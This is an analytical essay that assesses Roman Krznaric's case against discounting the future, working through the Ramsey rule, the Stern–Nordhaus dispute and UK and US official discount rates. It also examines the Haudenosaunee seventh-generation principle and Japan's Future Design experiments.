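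Ramsey himself may not have felt as strongly as the quotation suggests. Beard and Kaczmarek cite a passage, published in 1931, where he says he pictures the world in perspective, in time as well as space. He wrote that the world would eventually cool and everything would die, but that the present value of this was "almost nothing". This is very close to the image Krznaric uses to show what is wrong with discounting. It doesn't weaken the argument against $\delta$, but it means Krznaric can't rely much on Ramsey's authority.

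The growth term needs a different answer, because it doesn't reduce the weight given to future people's welfare. If consumption per person grew at 2% a year for 175 years, people would end up 32 times as rich as we are. With $\eta$ at 1, an extra pound would do them a thirty-second as much good as it would do us. The same reasoning supports taxing the rich to help the poor within one generation.

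Refusing to discount at all means setting $r$ to zero, which is also a choice about how to weigh people. A pound for someone 32 times as rich as us would then be worth as much as a pound for a malnourished child today, which Krznaric clearly doesn't want. A benefit of £1 a year for ever would also be worth more than any finite cost.

He could instead deny that later people will be richer, which would fit his view that growth is exceeding the planet's limits. The Ramsey rule would then support him. If consumption per person fell by 1% a year, with $\eta$ at 1 and $\delta$ at zero, the discount rate would be about −1%, and a benefit of £1 million in 50 years would be worth £1.65 million now.

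Freeman and Groom partly allow for this. They recommended cutting assumed growth from 2% to 1.5%, and proposed a starting discount rate of 1.5% for projects whose benefits come mainly in disasters, such as preparing for pandemics, because help is worth most when people are poor. Under their schedule for these projects, £1 million in a century would be worth about £339,000 today, more than four times as much as under the standard schedule.

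Even if the average person becomes richer, some people won't. Parfit objected that we shouldn't discount the welfare of people who are badly off just because they share a century with others who are doing well. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that the rich of that century should help them, as we would expect today's billionaires, not wealthy Victorians, to help today's poor. That reply is fair about aid but less convincing about harm, since we can't excuse a leak from our nuclear waste by saying that someone richer ought to have compensated the victims.

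### Greenland and the price of nature

Krznaric told Mason that he couldn't see how any amount of money could reverse the melting of the Greenland ice sheet, and that discounting ecological risks therefore made no moral or logical sense. He is attacking the growth term's assumption that consumption is all one thing, so that more cars and holidays can make up for less ice.

Economists can drop this assumption without giving up discounting. As people get richer while nature stays the same or shrinks, each remaining piece of nature becomes more valuable relative to everything else. Michael Hoel and Thomas Sterner, in *Discounting and Relative Prices* (2007), showed that in a simple model its relative price rises at the annual rate

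$$\frac{g - g_E}{\sigma},$$

where $g_E$ is the growth rate of what nature provides and $\sigma$ measures how easily other goods can replace it. A low $\sigma$ means that substitutes are poor.

Suppose first that income grows by 1.5% a year, nature provides a constant amount and $\sigma$ is 1. The price of nature then rises at the same rate as income, which is the default Freeman and Groom recommend for ecosystem services. At a discount rate of 3%, an ordinary benefit of £1 million in 30 years is worth £412,000 today. An ecosystem service provided in 30 years, and valued at £1 million in today's prices, is worth £644,000 today.

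If nature provides 0.5% less each year and $\sigma$ is only 0.5, the price rises by 4% a year, faster than the discount rate. An ecosystem service worth £1 million at today's prices would have a present value of about £2.6 million if it arrived in a century, so the most distant benefits would count for most.

As $\sigma$ approaches zero, the calculation stops being useful, because no amount of other goods can make up for the loss. Krznaric's example may be such a case. Freeman and Groom accept that irreplaceable goods need separate treatment. For biodiversity, they point to a proposal to set a target and derive a price from it. For extinctions and other irreversible losses, they favour methods that put a value on keeping options open.

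So Krznaric is right that a richer future may be unable to buy back what we destroy. Economists can account for this by adjusting the relative price of nature, but in practice they often haven't. Without the adjustment, an analyst discounts the benefits of a wetland as if they were cash. Some UK departments already make it, but many of the academics and survey respondents whom Freeman and Groom consulted worried that the Treasury's guidance on it was underdeveloped.

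### How much should the present give up?

The main argument for a positive $\delta$ is that without it, people alive now might have to give up nearly everything. Beard and Kaczmarek describe a miser who doesn't care when he enjoys his wealth. Whatever he leaves invested will grow, so he always has a reason to wait, and he lives in abject poverty even as he grows rich. Ramsey avoided this result, even with $\delta$ at zero, because extra consumption does less good as people get richer. In his solution, a society saves less of its income as it approaches "bliss", the point at which consuming more would make nobody happier.

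The sacrifice can still be enormous. Suppose that investments earn 4% a year and nothing else makes people richer. If a society saves a share $s$ of its income, consumption grows at 4% times $s$. It is saving the right amount when the return on investment equals the discount rate, so

$$4\% = \delta + \eta \,(4\% \times s), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad s = \frac{4\% - \delta}{4\% \times \eta}.$$

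Stern used 0.1% for $\delta$ and 1 for $\eta$. With those values $s$ is 97.5%, so people would have to live on a fortieth of their income. The Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta raised this objection to Stern's review. The model overstates how much people would need to save, since new technology makes later people richer even if nobody saves, but it shows how demanding Stern's values could be.

Pure time preference isn't a good way to fix this, however. Raising $\delta$ to 1% only lowers the saving rate to 75%, whereas leaving $\delta$ at 0.1% and raising $\eta$ to 3 lowers it to 32.5%. Most of the problem comes from giving too little weight to the fact that the people who sacrifice are poorer than those who benefit.

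When Nordhaus argued for a high $\eta$, Stern and a colleague replied that he would then also have to favour massive redistribution among people alive today. If $\eta$ is 3, an extra pound does $5^3 = 125$ times as much good for someone with a fifth of your income. A transfer to that person would be worth making even if more than 99% of the money were lost on the way. Krznaric might welcome this, because it gives the malnourished children he mentions a strong claim against richer people in the future, which his three arguments don't.

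Parfit and Cowen had another reply to the argument from sacrifice. If we think no generation has to give up more than a certain amount, we should adopt that limit directly. A discount rate is a poor substitute because it also gives less weight to harms we could avoid with little sacrifice. With $\delta$ at 1%, one death now would outweigh 140 deaths 500 years from now, even if we could prevent those deaths with almost no sacrifice.

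Beard and Kaczmarek nonetheless defend a declining concern for future welfare, partly on grounds of special relationships. They discuss the philosopher Andreas Mogensen's suggestion that the present generation as a whole may care most about the next one, because its members are our children, and less about more distant descendants. Mogensen concedes that this argument depends on distance in the family tree, not in time. And while parents may spend more on their own children than on strangers, they may not poison strangers to save money. Kinship could justify giving less to people in the distant future, but it is a poor excuse for harming them, as in Parfit's example of the arrow.

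A better reason for a small $\delta$ is that there may be no future people to receive the benefit. Stern's 0.1% was an allowance only for human extinction. Krznaric should accept something like it, since he cites Toby Ord's one-in-six estimate of the risk over the next century. Spread evenly, that is about 0.18% a year. If that annual risk continued, a benefit 175 years away would keep 73% of its weight. Parfit preferred to include this risk in the estimate of the benefit itself, which gives the same result. Either way, the allowance should cover only risks that the decision can't change. Otherwise, we would perversely give less weight to a project that prevents extinction because extinction is likely without it.

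### Stern, Nordhaus and official rates

Stern and Nordhaus reached very different conclusions about climate change, largely because they chose different discount rates. Martin Daunton, an economic historian, compared them in a Gresham College lecture, *Intergenerational Justice*. At Stern's 1.4%, $1 trillion of damage a century from now has a present value of $247 billion, and at 6% it is $2.5 billion. Both figures are slightly lower than annual compounding would give. Stern recommended spending 1% of total production on cutting emissions, and Nordhaus about a tenth of that.

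The dispute is only partly about $\delta$. In one version, Nordhaus set $\delta$ at 1.5%, $\eta$ at 2 and growth at about 2%, which gave a discount rate of 5.5%. That was 4.1 percentage points higher than Stern's rate, and the difference in $\delta$ accounted for only 1.4 of those points.

Stern and Nordhaus also disagree about what a discount rate is for. Stern derived his from ethical premises, while Nordhaus wanted a rate that matched the returns people can get on investments, so that money goes where it does the most good, whether that is slowing global warming, curing tropical diseases or funding basic research. On Daunton's figures, $2.5 billion invested at 6% would grow to $1 trillion in a century. If preventing the climate damage cost $10 billion now, we could invest that money instead and leave our descendants $4 trillion.

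This is a good argument if we invest the money and several generations leave it alone. Ramsey's model similarly assumed that no later generation would selfishly consume the savings. A government that rejects a sea wall because other investments have a higher return, and then spends the money on a tax cut, hasn't compensated the people the wall would have protected. The $4 trillion also wouldn't help much if the damage is the kind Krznaric has in mind when he talks about Greenland.

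Most specialists now prefer a rate closer to Stern's. Moritz Drupp and colleagues surveyed more than 200 experts for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). The experts' median rate for long-term public projects, excluding any risk premium, was 2%, and more than three-quarters found that figure acceptable. Their median for $\delta$ was 0.5%. Freeman and Groom, who also worked on that survey, chose the same two figures in 2026 and added 1% for risk, for a total of 3%. They would drop the Treasury's extra calculation without $\delta$. For projects that span generations, they want officials to report the undiscounted benefits by date so that ministers can discuss fairness separately.

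The United States, by contrast, has returned to higher rates. The White House budget office adopted a main rate of 2% in 2023, but in January 2025 President Trump ordered a return to the office's 2003 guidance, which uses 3% and 7%. At 7%, a benefit of $1 million in 50 years is worth $34,000 today, so Krznaric's claim that such benefits become negligible is roughly true at that rate.

### Caring for the place

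Krznaric's alternative comes from Janine Benyus, who helped found biomimicry, the practice of learning from nature's designs. Her idea is that species last for ten thousand generations or more by caring for the place their offspring will depend on. Krznaric concludes that we should live within the limits of our environment, using resources no faster than nature renews them and producing no more waste than it can absorb. He likens this to the "land ethic" of the naturalist Aldo Leopold, who judged actions by whether they tended to preserve the living community around them.

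This is doubtful as biology. Natural selection favours organisms that leave more surviving offspring, not those that hold back for the sake of distant descendants. A bird that keeps its nest clean is protecting the chicks in it now. Locusts strip the fields they feed on, and most species that ever lived are extinct. But people could have good reason to live within ecological limits even if other species don't.

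Such limits have advantages over a discount rate. A cap on damage protects people in 500 years as much as people in five, and nobody has to guess how rich they will be. It also suits things that money can't replace. The target-based pricing that Freeman and Groom mention works in a similar way, and the Treasury already does something like it for carbon. The government first decides how much damage to allow, and analysts then work out what it costs to stay within that limit. They can still use a discount rate to find the cheapest way to meet it.

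Someone still has to decide where the limit lies and how quickly to get back within it. Krznaric told Mason that humanity uses the equivalent of about 1.6 Earths a year. Getting down to one would require a 37.5% cut. Making that cut in five years would cause severe hardship for people now alive, many of them poor, while taking forty years would pass on much more damage. Benyus's principle sets the goal without specifying how quickly to reach it, and choosing the pace means weighing one generation's losses against another's.

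Governments also have to choose among projects that all respect the limits. Krznaric's hospital and tidal power scheme might both do so, but there may be money for only one. No nuclear waste store is perfectly safe, so a government has to decide how much to spend on making a leak less likely. It could set $\delta$ to reflect only the risk of extinction, treat poisoned land as irreplaceable, and publish the undiscounted harm next to the discounted figure. That would meet most of Krznaric's objections, but the government would still have to estimate how well off the people near the store will be, and how much a pound spent on their safety is worth compared with a pound spent on a clinic now.

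## What is the seventh-generation principle, and what does it add to his case?

Under the seventh-generation principle, people making an important decision should consider how it will affect the seventh generation after them. Krznaric takes the principle from the Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois, the confederacy of the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga, Seneca and Tuscarora nations. When he addressed Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on Biodiversity Loss, almost the only text on his slides, *How to Be a Good Ancestor* (2022), was a statement by Oren Lyons, an Onondaga chief and faithkeeper. In the statement, which comes from his 1980 essay *An Iroquois Perspective*, Lyons explains that one of a chief's first mandates is to relate every decision to the welfare of the seventh generation to come. In council the chiefs ask, "Will this be to the benefit of the seventh generation?"

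### Seven spans and seven generations

Lyons attributes the instruction to the Peacemaker, who united the original five nations under the Great Law of Peace at least five centuries ago. In a 2008 talk, *Looking Toward the Seventh Generation*, Lyons said the Peacemaker told the chiefs to decide on behalf of the seventh generation coming, whose faces are "looking up from the earth", and not to think of themselves, their families or even their own generation. Shortly before, he had warned them that they would need skin seven spans thick, like tree bark, to withstand abuse from their own family and friends.

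The best-known printed text of the Great Law doesn't mention the seventh generation. Arthur C. Parker, an archaeologist at the New York State Museum, published the text in 1916, according to Fordham University's *About the Iroquois Constitution*. In Parker's text, a chief with skin seven spans thick can withstand anger and criticism. He must also keep in view the coming generations, including "the unborn of the future Nation", but the text doesn't specify how many. A sceptic could suspect that the number seven first described the chief's skin and was later applied to the generations.

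There isn't much evidence for that. Lyons treats thick skins and the coming seven generations as separate instructions. So does Kayanesenh Paul Williams, a lawyer at the Six Nations' Grand River Territory in Ontario who has worked for Indigenous nations for forty years. He discusses them in different sections of *Kayanerenkó:wa*, his study of the Great Law (Williams, 2018).

The number's absence from Parker's text doesn't show that it is recent either. Williams and Nelson (1995), in *Kaswentha*, a paper for Canada's Royal Commission on Aboriginal Peoples, point out that the Great Law has no official version and that the earliest written ones were then only about 150 years old. They used four versions, all from speakers or chiefs at Grand River, and concluded that it didn't matter which they quoted as long as the principles were consistent. They see the law as a set of principles rather than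 precise words, so a single English text can't be relied on to include a specific number.

A version of the law in print by 1916 told chiefs to consider the unborn. Lyons and Williams are good evidence that Haudenosaunee people now teach seven generations as part of the law. Neither fact establishes that the Peacemaker said "seven", though the principle could be a good one even if he didn't.

### How far ahead is that?

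Lyons doesn't always word the principle the same way. PBS's *Seven Generations* quotes him telling chiefs to decide for "the seven generations coming", in the plural. Katsi Cook, a Mohawk midwife, uses both the singular and the plural within a few lines (Cook Barreiro, in *Remember the seventh generation*). Taken literally, the singular form would allow a decision that ruined the next six generations but helped the seventh, which is surely not what Lyons or Cook has in mind.

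Seven generations come to about 175 years, but Williams doesn't treat this as a limit. Quoted in *peacemaking flows for generations downstream*, he says that considering the seventh generation means thinking beyond what we can physically see, "downstream and around the bend in the river".

Others count seven generations with the speaker in the middle. An *Indian Country Today* article, reposted by Pam (2022) as *How to Honor the Seven Generations*, attributes this count to Vine Deloria Jr., a Standing Rock Sioux scholar. His seven generations run from our great-grandparents to our great-grandchildren. That reaches only about 75 years ahead, to people we might meet, whom the writer contrasts with "some imagined futuristic peoples" two centuries away. *Aanikobijigan and Seven Generations Thinking in Ojibwe Culture* connects the Ojibwe's own seven-generations teaching to a word that can mean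 either a great-grandparent or a great-grandchild, which gives the same span as Deloria's. These examples show that "seven generations" can mean different things to different peoples. They don't show that Lyons has miscounted, because neither Deloria nor the Ojibwe are Haudenosaunee.

The choice of reading matters for buried nuclear waste. Suppose a store will leak in a thousand years, or forty generations. If each generation looks exactly seven ahead, nobody will find anything wrong with the store for more than eight hundred years, by which time it may be very hard to fix. Williams's reading avoids this problem, because people living a thousand years from now are certainly around the bend in the river. But it lacks the definite horizon that makes the principle easy to apply.

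### A duty that comes with the job

Krznaric addresses the Scales, the Arrow and the Baton to everyone alive, so each of us can easily leave the duty to someone else. The Haudenosaunee assign it to their chiefs, who, according to Williams and Nelson, must weigh how every decision affects peace, the coming seven generations and the natural world. The women of each clan choose its chiefs and can remove them for misconduct. Cook adds that clan mothers must continually remind leaders to consider the seventh generation.

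This partly answers the worry about guardians for the unborn. Israel could abolish its ombudsman's post, but if every lawmaker has the duty, there is no separate post to abolish. The clan's women can dismiss a chief who neglects the unborn, although the unborn can't do so themselves. But the arrangement works only if the living take it seriously. A parliament that merely added the seventh generation to its oath of office would probably change very little.

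The chiefs' question also leaves them a lot to work out. Scott Manning Stevens, a citizen of the Akwesasne Mohawk Nation who teaches at Syracuse University, discussed it with Gadoua (2024) in *What Does Seventh-Generation Thinking Mean?*. His example is a proposed dam or road through Haudenosaunee territory. The road looks good now, but the chiefs have to ask what someone in the seventh generation would think of it. Stevens calls this "an act of imagination, not research", because there is no data. The question might well stop a council from approving a road with brief benefits, but it is much less help in deciding how many clinics to give up for a safer waste store, where both choices would benefit someone.

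### Kin and strangers

The Haudenosaunee see the unborn as already belonging to particular families and nations. Rick Hill, who is Tuscarora, told PBS that he is connected to "a community that transcends time", and that his job is to take what he inherited, add to it and send it on. Personal names are also passed on. Williams and Nelson explain that each name belongs to a clan and only one living person is supposed to hold it. When that person dies, the name returns to the clan for someone else to use. The Great Law also makes the clans owners of the soil and gives the land to the women. A woman deciding how to use a field may therefore know the clan, and perhaps the name, of someone who will depend on it in 2200.

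This suggests a way for Krznaric to get around the non-identity problem. A different energy policy would lead to different people being born, but the same nation would still exist, and poisoned land would leave that nation worse off. But a duty to one's own nation doesn't obviously extend to other nations.

Krznaric also uses the Māori idea of whakapapa, often translated as genealogy, to connect the dead, the living and the unborn. In *Indigenous Philosophy and Intergenerational Justice*, the Māori philosopher Krushil Watene explains that the word literally means to place in layers. It covers relationships with land, rivers and animals as well as people, from the origins of the universe to as far forward as anyone can imagine. Watene adds that descendants have a kind of power over us, because it will be up to them how they remember us and whether our hopes for a world we won't live to see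 survive.

These relationships can require sacrifices now. Watene's examples include the rāhui, a temporary restriction on using a place. Te Kawerau ā Maki, a Māori tribal community, used one to keep people out of the Waitākere forest and slow a disease that was killing its kauri trees. In *We are all ancestors-in-training*, the Māori lawyer Kingi Snelgar (2026) directly compares whakapapa with the Haudenosaunee principle. He counts seven generations behind him and seven ahead, and describes a person as "a link" rather than the centre.

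The seventh-generation principle fits awkwardly with Krznaric's appeal to trillions of strangers over 50,000 years. If the birth rate stays constant, as he assumes, about 24 billion people will be born in the next seven generations, or 175 years. That is roughly a third of one percent of his total, but still three times the number of people now alive, so he could make his Scales argument over seven generations without relying on anyone born later.

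Kinship can extend well beyond the family you know. A child born seven generations from now could have 128 ancestors in your generation. If you care what that child inherits, you have a reason to care how the other 127 behave, even though most of them will be strangers to you. Over many thousands of years, anyone alive today whose family line survives will probably become an ancestor of everyone. But by then, being kin means little more than being human, and we already had reason not to wound the stranger in Parfit's wood, whether or not they are kin. Kinship supports the Baton, in which each generation passes on what it received, more than it supports a calculation about the next 50,000 years.

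### Who may borrow the principle?

Deloria was extremely annoyed by the romantic way people used the seven generations. The article reporting his view attributes this to a "destructive myth of mystical, all seeing Natives". It also applies the principle to a practical dispute over how about seventy Native governments can honour the seven generations while removing individuals or whole families from their citizenship rolls.

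The phrase has also become a slogan. Seventh Generation, an American brand of detergents and nappies that Unilever bought in 2016, takes its name from the principle. Tune Into Leadership's *Presencing the Future* recommends it as "an inspiringly mature life philosophy". In this form, people can admire the principle without doing anything about Haudenosaunee law or land.

Later in his 2008 talk, Lyons turned to *terra nullius*, the doctrine behind Krznaric's *tempus nullius*. He traced it from papal bulls of 1493 into American law through a Supreme Court decision of 1823, and complained that the court had recently relied on the same reasoning against the Oneidas in a dispute over taxes. Krznaric uses the doctrine mainly as a comparison, while Lyons treats it as part of a continuing dispute over who owns the land. As *peacemaking flows for generations downstream* points out, land where the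 Peacemaker walked has also been damaged and is now a Superfund site, which means the US government has listed it for a clean-up of toxic waste.

Krznaric's slide credits Lyons, the Onondaga Nation and the confederacy. But in a TED talk transcribed on Amara, he attributes seventh-generation decision-making more broadly to many Native American communities. Several peoples have such teachings, but they aren't all the same, as the rival counts show. Stevens warns that "one size does not fit all", even where Indigenous peoples share key concepts.

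But he also wants a wider public to understand these ideas, and other Indigenous speakers have offered them to outsiders. Cook, speaking on the National Mall in Washington, urged the world's leaders to think of the seventh generation. In Soyer and Hart's interview *Shoshone Nation leader Darren Parry*, Parry, a leader of the Northwestern Shoshone, recommended the principle to US legislators. The Protecting Mother Earth Conference's *Bemidji Statement on Seventh Generation Guardianship* (2006) invited families, communities and governments to become guardians of the places around them.

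The Peacemaker also meant the Great Law to spread. In a passage Williams and Nelson quote, any person or nation may follow the white roots of the Tree of Peace to its trunk and shelter there, provided they obey its laws. So outsiders are welcome to the principle, but taking only the line about future generations leaves out most of what the law requires, including on peace and the natural world.

### Speaking for the people of 2060

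Krznaric cites Japan's Future Design movement as evidence that this kind of thinking can change decisions. In his TED talk, he describes residents meeting to discuss plans for their town. Half take part as themselves, while the others wear ceremonial robes and imagine that they live in 2060. He reports that the second group systematically favours far more transformative plans, on everything from healthcare to climate change.

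Krznaric says the movement draws on seventh-generation decision-making, which is roughly right. In *Designing the world with future generations in mind*, its founder, Tatsuyoshi Saijo (2022), recalls suggesting, at a dinner in Massachusetts about ten years earlier, that people negotiate with imaginary future people. Only then did another guest tell him about the Iroquois, and he read about them online that night. Saijo believes they pretended to be seven generations ahead when making important decisions. That practice is closer to Stevens's act of imagination than to anything in Parker's text.

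Saijo and his colleagues tested the idea in a laboratory (Kamijo, Komiya et al., 2016, *Negotiating with the future*). They put students into groups of three, with each group representing one generation in a sequence. Each group could take a smaller payment or a larger one that reduced what later groups could earn.

Suppose the larger payment is 3,600 yen and the smaller one 2,700, and that taking the larger one lowers both amounts by 900 yen for every later group. If five groups in a row take the larger payment, they earn 3,600, 2,700, 1,800, 900 and nothing, for a total of 9,000 yen. If all five take the smaller one, they earn 2,700 each, for a total of 13,500, and only the first group earns less than it would have if all five had taken the larger payment.

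In some groups of three, the experimenters asked one member to negotiate on behalf of future generations. Of these groups, 60% chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% of the others. This is a large difference, but the experimenters had already told one member which side to take, so only two were left to persuade. The later "generations" were also living people playing for modest sums, so the experiment didn't test whether people would make large sacrifices for those not yet born.

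Results outside the laboratory suggest that the effect may depend on who takes part. Shahrier and colleagues ran the game with members of the public in Bangladesh, where rural groups chose the sustainable option more often than urban ones. Anthropocene Magazine's *Climate scientists experiment with connecting people in the present with people in the future* (2024) describes a related study in which just thinking about future generations made people more willing to make sacrifices for them, although the effect did not appear in men.

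The evidence from Japanese towns involves real decisions but is less controlled. In 2015 the government asked municipalities for a vision of 2060, and Yahaba, a town of 28,000 people, held discussions for about six months. Saijo reports that residents thinking from the present kept returning to current problems, such as a shortage of nursing homes. He says those who imagined living in 2060 were more creative and proposed a park based on *Night on the Galactic Railroad*, a story by the local writer Kenji Miyazawa. The mayor later declared Yahaba a Future Design town. Saijo says that citizens who have become "Future Designers" now create more than 80% of its policies, though he doesn't explain how he calculated that figure.

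Residents of the city of Uji were arguing over old meeting halls that had become too costly to run. One of them strongly insisted on keeping the halls. A month later, after looking back at the problem from an imagined future, the residents proposed meeting in empty school classrooms instead. This example is more persuasive than the park, because the proposal would save money and still give people somewhere to meet. But the residents had also had a month to think, which might have changed some minds even without imagining the future.

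Both accounts come from the movement's founder, and a bolder plan isn't necessarily better for the people who inherit it. The Yahaba groups were also looking only 45 years ahead, less than two generations, so many of their members could expect to live to 2060. A resident aged 40 during the discussions will be 85 in 2060, and may prefer the nursing home to the park.
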